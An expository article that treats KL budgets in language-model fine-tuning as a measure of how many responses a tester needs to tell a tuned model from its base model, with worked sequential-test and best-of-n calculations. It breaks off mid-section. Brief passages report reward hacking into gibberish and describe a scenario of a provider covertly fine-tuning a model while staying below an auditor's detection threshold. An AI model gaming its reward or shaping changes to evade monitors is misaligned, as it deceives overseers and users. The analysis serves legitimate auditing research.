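# KL budgets in language-model fine-tuning, read as distinguishability from the base model

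## What a KL budget limits, and the question of its statistical meaning

Developers usually train a language model to predict text, then adjust it (fine-tune it) so that its answers suit some purpose. A common method of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This can change the model a great deal, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model. They usually measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, finds this penalty in most current implementations and describes much of the research as a study of how to use a "KL budget".

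A KL budget is a number, say 10 nats per response. KL divergence originated in statistics as a measure of how well data can tell two sources apart, so the budget should mean something to a person comparing the fine-tuned model's outputs with the base model's. Working out whether it does, and exactly what it means, takes some mathematics.

### The model, the reward and the penalty

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. So for any prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over responses y, known in reinforcement learning as a policy. The reference policy, ρ, is the model before reinforcement learning. The tuned policy, π, starts as a copy of ρ, and reinforcement learning then changes it.

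The scoring rule often has to come from people, because nobody has a formula for "vividly descriptive" or "a good summary". In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI developed a method for this that later work widely adopted. They showed human labelers a passage with four continuations and asked for the best one. They then trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score r(x, y). Training raises the score of the chosen continuation relative to the other three. About 5,000 such choices were enough to match a style, and they used 60,000 for summarization.

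The reward model is an imperfect approximation of human labels, which are themselves noisy. When the paper's authors labeled the same examples, they agreed on which of four options was best only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Training then maximizes a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

The logarithm is the log-likelihood ratio. It is positive when the tuned policy gives the response more probability than the reference policy, and negative when it gives less. The KL coefficient β sets how heavily this log ratio counts against the score. The average penalty over responses sampled from the tuned policy equals β times the KL divergence.

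### KL divergence and the nat

For a single prompt, the definition is

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

where the sum runs over all responses. Averaging over prompts gives the figure that a budget limits. In words, it is the expected log-likelihood ratio when the tuned policy does the writing.

Suppose a model answers a certain prompt with only "yes" or "no". The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and the tuned policy says "yes" 90% of the time. The log-likelihood ratio is ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, for "yes" and ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, for "no". The KL divergence is the average of these ratios, weighted by how often the tuned policy gives each answer, which is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37 nats. Nats are the unit used with natural logarithms. A log-likelihood ratio of one nat means that the tuned policy makes the text e times (about 2.7 times) as probable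 as the reference policy does. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, and it has no general upper limit. It also depends on direction. In the yes/no case, if the reference policy wrote the responses, the average evidence for the policy that wrote them would be 0.51 nats rather than 0.37. In the direction used for the penalty, KL divergence is large, as Lambert notes, when the tuned policy puts a lot of probability on text that is unlikely under the reference policy. It increases much less when the tuned policy drops responses. A tuned policy that dropped half of the reference policy's responses (by probability) and kept the rest in proportion would have a KL divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

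That last calculation shows roughly how large real budgets are. Keeping only a fraction p of the reference policy's responses produces a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for cheerful writing, in continuations of 24 tokens. Six nats corresponds to keeping only one response in about 400, and ten nats to one in about 22,000. Actual training raises and lowers probabilities everywhere at once instead of simply discarding responses, but the scale is right, and ten nats is a large change to a sentence or two of text.

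### Each β implies a policy, and so a KL value

The penalized objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best tuned policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). The constant Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one.

*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing model outputs, has a short proof. Fix a prompt, and add a Lagrange multiplier λ to enforce that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y | x) to zero gives

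r(x, y) − β (log [π(y | x)/ρ(y | x)] + 1) + λ = 0

So the log-likelihood ratio of each response equals its reward divided by β, plus a constant shared by all responses. Exponentiating gives the formula above, and the constant is set so that the probabilities sum to one. For any positive β the objective is strictly concave, so the maximizer is unique.

The yes/no example shows the effect. "Yes" earns a reward of 1, "no" earns 0, and the reference policy is again split evenly between them.

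| β | Probability of "yes" at the optimum | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.455 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| approaching 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Once the reward and the reference policy are fixed, β determines the KL divergence, and a lower β gives a higher divergence. Some developers tune β to get the divergence they want. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes doing this, and judging the divergence by whether the model keeps its helpfulness score and a roughly constant entropy (a measure of how varied its output is).

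The coefficient β is hard to interpret alone because it has units of reward per nat. If every reward doubles, β must double too, or the policy changes. To address this, Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward model so that its scores on the reference policy's responses had mean 0 and variance 1. They used a β of 0.1 for summarizing news articles, so at the optimum, further divergence would raise reward by a tenth of a standard deviation per nat. For summaries of Reddit posts they used 0.03, a much weaker penalty on divergence. A figure in nats doesn't depend on the reward scale, which makes it the better candidate for a statistical reading.

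Real training also stops short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues ran a test where they could estimate the best achievable reward at each KL value. After two million training continuations, the model's reward was still significantly below that estimate, though longer training mostly closed the gap. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, so for some experiments the researchers varied β during training to hold the divergence at a target.

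### What the penalty is for

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. First, it acts as an entropy bonus, rewarding the policy for varied output. Second, it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. The reward model was trained on human choices among the reference policy's responses, so its scores for very different text are extrapolation. Third, they relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic in the style tasks, where labelers judged only style.

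The paper also shows that without the KL penalty, a model trained to write positive text produced the same nonsense for every prompt shown, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The scoring model rated this as 99.97% likely to be positive. Replacing the penalty with a plain entropy bonus made the output somewhat more varied, but it was still gibberish. So the first of the three reasons, variety, is not enough to explain why the penalty helps. The penalty also pulls the model toward one particular distribution, which happens to be fluent.

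A bug in the same project also illustrated this point. It flipped the sign of the reward but left the pull toward the reference policy working. Training therefore favored the text that labelers would rate worst. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, which remained coherent throughout.

Three years later, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) wrote in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the motivation for the penalty "is not widely understood". They pointed to a problem that remains even with a perfect reward model. Without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text (or on several, if they tie), as in the last row of the table above. A model that can produce only one text is undesirable, however good that text is. They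 treat the reference policy as a prior belief about what text should look like, the reward as evidence, and the reweighted optimum as the Bayesian posterior. This explains the form of the penalty rather well but its size much less, and they concede that it offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as β.

More recent descriptions of the penalty's purpose are similar to the original ones. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes the penalty as preventing over-optimization of the reward and preserving fluency. Lambert also identifies over-optimization as the main concern, and adds that a very large KL value during training can indicate a bug.

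These purposes all concern the quality of the text or the reliability of the score, and none involves someone comparing outputs to work out whether the model has changed.

### The detection question

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, Kullback and Leibler introduced the KL divergence for the statistical problem of discriminating between populations. In the case of language models, a tester might receive responses and have to decide whether the tuned policy or the reference policy wrote them. For each response, the tester computes the log-likelihood ratio, the same quantity that appears in the training penalty, and adds it to a running total. The total rises on average by the KL divergence with each response if the tuned policy wrote them, and tends to fall if the reference policy did.

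In the yes/no example, the total rises by about 0.37 nats per answer. A tester who wants twenty-to-one evidence needs a total of ln 20, or about 3 nats, which the average total reaches after roughly eight answers. The 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for cheerful writing is more than three times that threshold in a single continuation. KL is an average, so individual responses may give more or less evidence, and the conversion needs more care than this. Still, it suggests that a budget that seems strict in training may leave the fine-tuned model easy to tell from the base model.

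*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) converts the divergence between two language models into the average number of tokens a sequential test would need to tell the better model from the worse. Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to fine-tuning in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*. They argue that the usual objective offers no principled way to set β, and they model a contest between an agent that fine-tunes for reward and a monitor that watches the outputs and halts deployment once it detects a change.

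The answer depends on who is testing. In one of the cases that Harris and colleagues study, a company hosts a publicly available model and charges by the token. The company has a reason to quietly fine-tune the model toward longer answers, and an outside auditor has a reason to catch it, so detection has real consequences. In ordinary fine-tuning, nobody is hiding anything. The developer wants the model to change, and the number of responses needed to reveal the change only measures its size. That measure is legitimate, but it doesn't show whether a noticeable change is an improvement or whether a rarely noticeable one is harmful.

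The number of responses needed depends as much on the tester's access. Computing the running total above requires the probability of each response under both policies. The auditor in Harris and colleagues' experiments has the reference policy and knows what the company stands to gain, but lacks the company's tuned policy, so the auditor trains a stand-in and tests against that. A customer who sees only text has even less access. Less access can only raise the number of responses needed, so a count derived from KL divergence is a lower bound for anyone without both sets of probabilities.

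Detectability also depends on the number of responses. Evidence accumulates, so a tester who can compute both models' probabilities will eventually detect any divergence above zero. A budget can therefore be called undetectable only for a stated number of responses, since one conversation is a much weaker test than a million calls to a hosted model. The tester's tolerance for false alarms matters too, as does the choice of prompts, because the budget is an average over prompts and the change may be concentrated in a few of them. A complete claim would be that an auditor who can compute both models' probabilities and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm needs, on average, at least N responses to prompts of a specified kind.

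## Converting nats into a number of responses

In the yes/no example, dividing the evidence a tester wanted by the average evidence per answer gave an estimate of eight answers. A full conversion works the same way but also requires specifying how often the tester will be wrong. The figures below are calculations, not measurements of real models. They assume an ideal tester who has the prompts and responses and can compute the probability of each response under both policies. They also assume that one policy wrote all the responses, sampling each independently.

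### The likelihood-ratio test

Write ℓ for the log-likelihood ratio of a response. The probability of a set of independent responses is the product of their separate probabilities, so the log ratios add:

S = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N

If the N responses come from the tuned policy, each log-likelihood ratio averages K, so their sum averages NK. If they come from the reference policy, the sum averages −NK′, where K′ is the reverse KL divergence, KL(ρ, π).

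By Bayes' rule, the tester's log odds that the tuned policy is writing equal the log odds before seeing any text plus the total, S. When the tuned policy is the author, each response adds K to the log odds on average. *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing*, a thesis that applies the KL divergence to language data, recounts that Kullback derived the divergence this way in 1959.

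The tester still has to turn the total into a verdict. Take a single response, and suppose that the two policies are equally likely to have written it. If the tester answers "tuned" whenever y appears, the answer is wrong when the reference policy wrote y, which adds ½ρ(y | x) to the overall error. Answering "reference" adds ½π(y | x) instead. The best choice for each y is the one that adds less, so the detection error is

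P_err = ½ Σ min[π(y | x), ρ(y | x)]

The likelihood-ratio test answers "tuned" when the log-likelihood ratio is positive and "reference" when it is negative. If one policy is more likely beforehand, only the threshold changes. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) note in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that this test, with a suitable threshold, minimizes the average error among all tests on the same text.

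In the yes/no example, the best test on one answer is to guess "tuned" after a "yes" and "reference" after a "no". This test is wrong for half of the reference policy's answers and a tenth of the tuned policy's, so the detection error is 30%.

### Which error falls at rate K

A false alarm is a verdict of "tuned" when the reference policy generated the responses, and a miss is a verdict of "reference" when the tuned policy generated them. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses.

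The classical Chernoff–Stein lemma connects these errors to KL divergence. As Lami (2025) states it in *A doubly composite Chernoff-Stein lemma and its applications*, if the tester keeps one error below a fixed level, the smallest achievable value of the other falls exponentially with the number of observations, at a rate given by a KL divergence. With the direction of KL used in the penalty, false alarms fall at rate K. If the tester accepts 5% misses, for example, false alarms fall roughly as e^(−NK).

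Any set of responses with total S = t is e^t times as probable under the tuned policy as under the reference policy, so the sets with a total of at least t have a combined probability of at most e^(−t) under the reference policy. Under the tuned policy, the total is usually close to NK if N is large. The tester can therefore set the threshold a little below NK and still detect the tuned policy 95% of the time, with a false-alarm rate not much above e^(−NK).

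The same argument, with the policies exchanged, gives the miss rate. When the reference policy is writing, the total is usually near −NK′. If the tester sets the threshold a little above that, the miss rate falls roughly as e^(−NK′). Auditors usually fix the false-alarm rate and ask how often they will miss a change. In a test of fixed size, that depends on K′, which the training penalty doesn't directly limit, so a KL budget is hard to use as an audit guarantee.

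The two directions of KL can differ greatly when the tuned policy only drops some of the reference policy's responses. If the responses it keeps have total probability p under the reference policy, K is ln(1/p). K′ is infinite, because a single dropped response proves that the reference policy was the source. A tester who answers "tuned" unless a dropped response appears will never miss the tuned policy. A false alarm occurs only if N responses from the reference policy include no dropped ones, which has probability p^N, or exactly e^(−NK). If the dropped responses made up half the probability, ten responses would reduce the false alarm rate to about one in a thousand.

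### Wald's sequential test

If N is fixed in advance, a tester has to trade the speed at which one error rate falls against the speed at which the other does. A tester who can keep asking for responses can avoid this compromise by using Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which attains both KL divergences at once as the error rates' speeds of decline. Li and Wang (2024) describe this difference in *A Unified Study on Sequentiality in Universal Classification with Empirically Observed Statistics*.

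The tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate α and miss rate β, and sets two limits for the running total:

upper limit = log [(1 − β)/α], lower limit = log [β/(1 − α)]

The tester stops and says "tuned" if the total reaches the upper limit, or "reference" if it reaches the lower limit. Otherwise the tester asks for another response. With both error rates at 1%, the limits are plus and minus ln 99, or about 4.6 nats.

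Sequences that end in a verdict of "tuned" are at least e^(upper limit) times as probable under the tuned policy as under the reference policy. Their total probability is 1 − β under the tuned policy and α under the reference policy, so the upper limit is at most log [(1 − β)/α]. Wald's approximation treats the accumulated log-likelihood ratio as landing exactly on the limit, which turns this into an equality.

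The average number of responses then follows from Wald's identity: the average total at the stopping point equals the average number of responses multiplied by the average evidence per response. When the tuned policy is writing, the test ends near +4.6 in 99% of cases and near −4.6 in 1%. The average total is therefore 0.98 × 4.6, or 4.5 nats, and

E[N] ≈ 4.5/K

A KL divergence of 0.01 nats per response would take roughly 450 responses to detect, and 0.1 nats would take 45. At 6 nats the formula gives 0.75, or about one response in practice. If the tester accepts a 5% error rate, the numerator drops to 2.65, and detecting 0.01 nats takes 265 responses. When the responses come from the reference policy, K′ replaces K, so confirming that a model is unchanged can take many more or many fewer responses than detecting that it has changed.

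No other test with these error rates can use fewer than 4.5/K responses on average when the responses come from the tuned policy. *DP-SPRT* (2025), a paper on sequential tests that protect private data, outlines the argument. The tester bases the verdict on the responses, so the verdict can't distinguish the two policies better than the responses do. If the verdict is "tuned" 99% of the time under the tuned policy and 1% of the time under the base model, the KL divergence between the two verdict distributions is 4.5 nats. Each response contributes K nats on average, so reaching 4.5 nats takes an average of at least 4.5/K responses.

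This calculation gives a KL budget a precise statistical meaning, and it uses the same direction of KL as the training penalty. The result is a lower bound on the number of responses. It is a good estimate when each response carries little evidence, because the total then stops close to the limit. When each response carries several nats, the total can end well past the limit, or one response can leave it short, so the tester has to request another.

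*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* uses the same test to calculate its token counts, with both error rates set to 5%. It compares two models on human writing, so neither model wrote the text. Each token raises the running total, on average, by the difference between the models' losses (average negative log probability per token). A difference of 0.01 nats would take about 265 tokens to establish. In fine-tuning, one of the two models wrote the text, so the difference in loss is the KL divergence.

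The same paper allows for an imperfect observer by dividing the evidence by a "slowdown" factor. An observer who extracts a tenth of the available evidence needs ten times as many tokens. The paper takes this framework from Barnett and Besiroglu, who used it to forecast when AI would have transformative effects. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* explains their approach as a sequential test in which a judge decides between "is human" and "is machine". In this test, the judge needs twice as long if the part of the model's loss that better prediction could remove is halved.

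### A fixed number of responses

An auditor who has N responses and can't get more needs to know the detection error at that N. In general, that error depends on the whole distribution of log-likelihood ratios, not just on their mean. If the ratios are Gaussian, however, K alone determines the error.

Suppose ℓ is Gaussian under the tuned policy, with mean K and variance v. The reference policy gives each text e^(−ℓ) times the tuned policy's probability. Because the reference policy's probabilities must sum to one, e^(−ℓ) must average one over texts sampled from the tuned policy. For a Gaussian, this average is exp(−K + v/2), so v = 2K. The same reweighting shows that ℓ is also Gaussian under the reference policy, with mean −K and variance 2K, so the two directions of KL are equal here.

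After N responses, the total has a mean of NK or −NK and a standard deviation of √(2NK). The tester answers "tuned" if the total is positive. An error requires the total to land on the wrong side of zero, which is √(NK/2) standard deviations from its mean. The detection error is therefore

P_err = Φ(−√(NK/2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture on asset prices, has the same formula in other notation, because economists use it to judge how easily data could rule out a pessimistic forecast.

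| K per response (nats) | Error, N = 1 | Error, N = 10 | Error, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 49% | 47% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 47% | 41% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 24% | under 0.0001% |
| 1 | 24% | 1.3% | under 0.0001% |
| 6 | 4.2% | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1.3% | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |

Detectability depends only on the product NK, so 10 nats in one response is as detectable as 0.01 nats in each of a thousand. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 6 nats for descriptive writing, at which an ideal tester would misjudge a single 24-token continuation about 4% of the time. They allowed 10 nats for cheerful writing, which lowers the error rate to about 1.3%. With ten continuations, the error would be negligible at either budget. To leave the tester nearly guessing after a thousand responses, the budget would have to be far below 0.001 nats per response.

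A test that fixes the number of responses in advance needs more of them than a sequential test needs on average. For an error of 1%, the Gaussian formula requires N = 10.8/K, while the sequential test averages 4.5/K. At K = 0.01, that is about 1,080 responses instead of 450. The ratio approaches four as the allowed error approaches zero.

The Gaussian assumption is reasonable when the total is a sum of many small, roughly independent contributions, as it is for a slight change spread over many responses. It is less justified for one response with a high KL value. A long response contains many tokens that each contribute some evidence, but every token depends on the ones before it. *Zero-Shot Statistical Tests for LLM-Generated Text Detection using Finite Sample Concentration Inequalities* (Radvand, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2025) deals with this dependence directly. Its test attributes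 a text to whichever of two language models gives it the higher average log probability, which is the likelihood-ratio test with a threshold of zero. The paper proves that both error probabilities fall exponentially with text length, provided that the average KL divergence per token stays above some minimum. The bound is quite loose for slight changes, because its exponent shrinks with the square of the divergence when the divergence is small.

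Pinsker's inequality also gives a lower bound on the detection error that holds for any distribution. The total variation distance between N responses from each policy is at most √(NK/2), so the error is at least ½(1 − √(NK/2)). At a budget of 0.001 nats, no test on 100 responses could bring the error below 39%. The Gaussian formula gives 41%. The lower bound falls to zero once NK reaches 2, so it is useless from there on, and a single response at 6 nats is well past that point.

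*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this bound to testers who judge a text only k tokens at a time. Their advantage over guessing is at most √(kK/2n), where n is the text's length in tokens and K is the KL for the whole text. For a 1,000-token response at 10 nats, a tester who looks at ten tokens at a time has an advantage of at most 0.22. A tester who reads the full response might still detect the change easily.

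### Best-of-n, worked exactly

Best-of-n sampling is a case that needs no Gaussian approximation. The developer draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them with a reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. This involves no training, but the returned responses follow a new distribution, so the procedure defines a new policy.

Let u be a response's reward rank: the fraction of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score below it. Assume that rewards are continuous and never tie. If the reference policy is writing, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n responses has a rank below u only if all n of them do, which has probability u^n. The density of its rank is therefore n·u^(n−1), and the log-likelihood ratio is

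ℓ = log n + (n − 1) log u

When best-of-n is writing, log u averages −1/n. Substituting this gives

K = log n − (n − 1)/n

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that this formula is exact when rewards have a continuous distribution and no two responses share a score. For the KL divergence in the opposite direction, the formula is K′ = n − 1 − log n, which grows much faster with n.

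With n = 16, for example, even the best possible response, with u = 1, is only 16 times as probable under best-of-16 as under the reference policy. It contributes 2.8 nats, and the sequential test requires 4.6 nats for 1% errors, so the test needs at least two good responses to decide for best-of-16. A response of median quality is about 2,000 times less probable under best-of-16 than under the reference policy, because all 16 draws would have to land in the bottom half. That is about 7.6 nats of evidence for the reference policy, so one such response is enough for the test to decide for the reference policy at the same error rate.

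The two densities are equal at u* = n^(−1/(n−1)). The best test on one response answers "tuned" when the rank is above u* and "reference" when it is below. Its false-alarm rate is 1 − u* and its miss rate is u*/n, so the total variation distance is

(1 − 1/n) · n^(−1/(n−1))

For n = 16, the cutoff is 0.83. The tester raises a false alarm for 17% of the reference policy's responses and misses 5% of the best-of-16 responses, for a detection error of 11%. The table compares the exact error on one response with the error that the Gaussian formula gives for the same K.

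| n | K (nats) | K′ (nats) | Exact error | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 38% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 26% | 29% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 12.2 | 11% | 17% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 58.8 | 3.9% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 992 | 0.4% | 4.3% |

The Gaussian formula works well for small n but increasingly understates how detectable best-of-n is as n grows. At n = 1,000 it is off by a factor of about eleven. The distribution of log-likelihood ratios is strongly lopsided, with a ceiling at log n and a long tail below zero, and a symmetric bell curve captures neither feature.

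*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used the formula for K in experiments with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. An ideal tester would misjudge a single best-of-60,000 response about 0.01% of the time, whereas the Gaussian formula gives 1.3% at 10 nats.

The assumption about ties can matter a great deal. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a model has a finite set of possible responses, the formula for K is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one with a higher reward. Best-of-n then returns the worse output with probability 1/2^n, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. At n = 16 the formula gives 1.84 nats. The detection error on one response is 25%, not 11%, because the reference policy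 also gives the better output half the time.

The formula is accurate when repeated draws are unlikely to produce the same response. Beirami and colleagues show that it overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference policy's most likely response. For this bound to guarantee an error below 0.1 nats at n = 16, no response can have a probability above about one in 5,000. At n = 1,000, the limit is about one in 20 million. A few paragraphs of open-ended writing could easily meet these limits, but a one-word answer to a factual question would not.

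### Equal KL, unequal detectability

Best-of-n is easier to detect than a Gaussian change with the same KL, but other changes can be far harder to detect. Suppose a tuned policy matches the reference policy except that, once in a thousand responses, it prints a particular string of 1,000 strange tokens. If the reference policy gives each of those tokens a probability of e^(−10), or about one in 22,000, the string's log-likelihood ratio is nearly 10,000 nats, which adds about 10 nats to the average over all responses. But a tester would learn almost nothing from the other 999 in every thousand responses.

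Four changes with a KL divergence of about 10 nats therefore give very different results on a single response:

| Change to the reference policy | Detection error |
|---|---|
| Keeps one response in 22,000 and drops the rest | 0.002% |
| Best-of-60,000 | 0.01% |
| Gaussian log-likelihood ratios | 1.3% |
| Prints the strange string once in 1,000 responses | 49.95% |

The tester needs about 3,900 responses to bring the error for the last of these policies down to 1%, because there is no real evidence until the string appears. The sequential formula, 4.5/K, gives less than one response, which is still correct as a lower bound but is a terrible estimate here.

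When the tester wants both errors to be equally small and the two distributions are fairly close, the number of observations required depends on the Hellinger divergence instead of KL. Pensia and colleagues give this number, up to constant factors, as log(1/δ)/h², where δ is now the acceptable error and h² is the Hellinger divergence, 1 − Σ √(π(y | x) ρ(y | x)). Hellinger divergence can't exceed one, so a rare response with an enormous log-likelihood ratio can't dominate it as it dominates KL. The strange-string policy has a Hellinger divergence of only about 0.0005, so detecting it takes thousands of responses.

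Their paper also gives an example in which the required number of observations depends on which source the tester expects. One source never produces a certain outcome, and the other produces it with a small probability ε. If the tester already thinks one source is much likelier, doing better than always guessing that source may take around 1/ε observations or considerably more, depending on which source it is. A KL budget contains no information about the tester's expectations.

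A small enough KL budget K guarantees that even an ideal tester will need many responses to distinguish the fine-tuned model from the base model, but the tester may also need many when K is large. Gao and colleagues similarly warn about using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods, since KL grows so differently under each method. A developer who wants more than a lower bound on that number of responses would have to record the distribution of log-likelihood ratios during training, along with their average.

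The best-of-n calculation also assumes that the tester has either the token probabilities or the reward model. The log-likelihood ratio depends on the text only through its reward rank, so a tester with the reward model wouldn't need the token probabilities. The tester would draw responses to the same prompt from the reference policy, score them, and see where the suspect response ranks. For n = 1,000 the cutoff is at about the 99.3rd percentile, so this would take at least several hundred reference responses per prompt. A tester who ranked the responses by a quality unrelated to the reward could only guess, because both policies would produce the same spread of ranks. Outsiders rarely have a developer's reward model and often lack the token probabilities too, which leaves them with less powerful tests that compare samples of text.

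## Counting KL per token, per response and per prompt

The conversions so far treat a whole response as one observation, but training code works with tokens. The KL figure in a log or a paper may be a total per response, an average per token, or an average over responses to many prompts. For long responses, these figures can differ by a factor of thousands.

### From tokens to responses

Log-likelihood ratios add across the tokens of a response, just as they add across responses:

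ℓ = Σ log [π(y_t | x, y_<t) / ρ(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Here y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is the part of the response before it. Suppose the tuned policy has written y_<t and is about to choose the next token. Averaged over that choice, the next term equals the KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions at that point. Averaging over everything the tuned policy might have written before it gives the chain rule, which Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, state for language models:

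KL(π, ρ) = E_π [Σ KL(π(· | x, y_<t), ρ(· | x, y_<t))]

The KL divergence of a response is the expected sum of its per-token divergences, on text that the tuned policy writes.

The sum of per-token divergences depends on which policy generated the text. In an extended version of the yes/no example, the model follows its answer with one of two reasons. After "yes", both policies give each reason a probability of 50%. After "no", the reference policy still does, but the tuned policy gives one reason a probability of 90%. The first token contributes 0.37 nats, as before. The second token also has a divergence of 0.37 nats after "no", but the tuned policy outputs "no" only 10% of the time, so it adds 0.04. The total, 0.40 nats, is the KL divergence of the tuned policy from the reference policy. On text from the reference policy, which outputs "no" half the time, the same sum would be 0.55 nats.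 This is not the KL divergence in either direction, because the reverse divergence is 0.77 nats.

Ziegler and colleagues' budgets of 6 and 10 nats applied to 24-token continuations, or 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. The conversion is simple because every continuation had the same length. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces that project's code, notes that the model kept sampling until it had 24 tokens, even if it produced an end-of-text marker earlier.

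Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. At 0.01 nats per token, a 10,000-token reasoning trace has a KL divergence of 100 nats. That is at least ten times the per-response figure in the 2019 experiments, even though the per-token figure is at least 25 times smaller. If the divergence were spread evenly across the trace, an ideal sequential tester with 1% error rates would need about 450 tokens on average to tell the tuned model from the base model. Keeping the whole trace within 10 nats would require an average of at most 0.001 nats per token.

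When the model determines where a response ends, the end-of-text marker counts as a token. If tuning changed only the length of responses, all the divergence would occur at the points where a response could have ended.

### What training code reports

Hugging Face gives an example of a three-token response whose log-likelihood ratios after one training update are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. Their sum is 0.26 nats and their mean is 0.09, and either could appear in a log as "KL".

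The sample code in *Regularization*, a chapter of Lambert's book, adds up the log probabilities of a response's tokens under each policy and subtracts one total from the other. A second line uses the full next-token distributions to compute the divergence, and divides by the number of responses in the batch, not the number of tokens. Other code averages over tokens. For example, *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) divides its per-token training objective by the number of tokens in the batch.

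Consider a batch of two responses, one with 100 tokens and the other with 10,000, each with 10 nats of divergence in total.

| Figure reported | Value (nats) |
|---|---|
| Sum over each response's tokens, averaged over responses | 10 |
| Mean over each response's tokens, averaged over responses | 0.05 |
| Mean over all tokens in the batch | 0.002 |

Only the top figure fits the formulas for counting responses. Multiplying the bottom figure by the average length of 5,050 tokens gives 10 nats again, but doing the same with the middle figure gives 255 nats, about 25 times the true total. Recovering the true total from that kind of average requires each response's length and mean KL per token.

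A developer who holds the per-token mean constant allows the per-response budget to grow with length. If training lengthens the average response from 500 tokens to 5,000, a mean of 0.01 nats per token allows 50 nats per response instead of 5. The mean can also fall without the policies becoming harder to tell apart. A 100-token answer with 10 nats of divergence averages 0.1 nats per token. Adding 900 tokens that both policies predict identically lowers the average to 0.01, but a tester who reads the response still gets 10 nats of evidence.

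Some logs also contain a KL figure that doesn't involve the reference policy. The 2019 code records an "approximate KL" between the policy before and after an update, to check that updates aren't too large. In the Hugging Face comparison, this figure was about 0.0004 nats per token early in training, while the target for divergence from the reference policy was 6 nats per response. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert explains that some recent methods for training AI agents drop the penalty for diverging from the reference policy and limit drift from the policy that generated the training text. A small KL figure from such a method may therefore give no information about the distance from the base model.

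### Averaging over prompts

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that researchers usually report the average KL divergence over a set of prompts. That average is the right measure for a tester who draws prompts from the same set, but it doesn't show how KL varies across prompts. An average of 0.1 nats per response could come from 0.1 nats on every prompt, or from 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest. A sequential tester needs about 45 responses in the first case, but may need only one in the second if they know which prompt to use. Readers could tell these cases apart if researchers also logged the highest percentiles across prompts.

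The spread also affects how well a developer can measure the average. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives a bound on the measurement error. One part of it shrinks only when the developer adds prompts, so extra responses to the same prompts can't make up for having too few. If every response takes the same compute, the bound is tightest with one response per prompt. If reading a new prompt takes more compute than writing a response, several responses per prompt become worthwhile, and at eight times the compute the formula gives four.

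### Estimating KL from single samples

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training code estimates KL from the responses it samples. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators that are now standard. Each turns the log-likelihood ratio ℓ of one sample into a number, and the code then averages these numbers:

k1 = ℓ

k2 = ℓ²/2

k3 = e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

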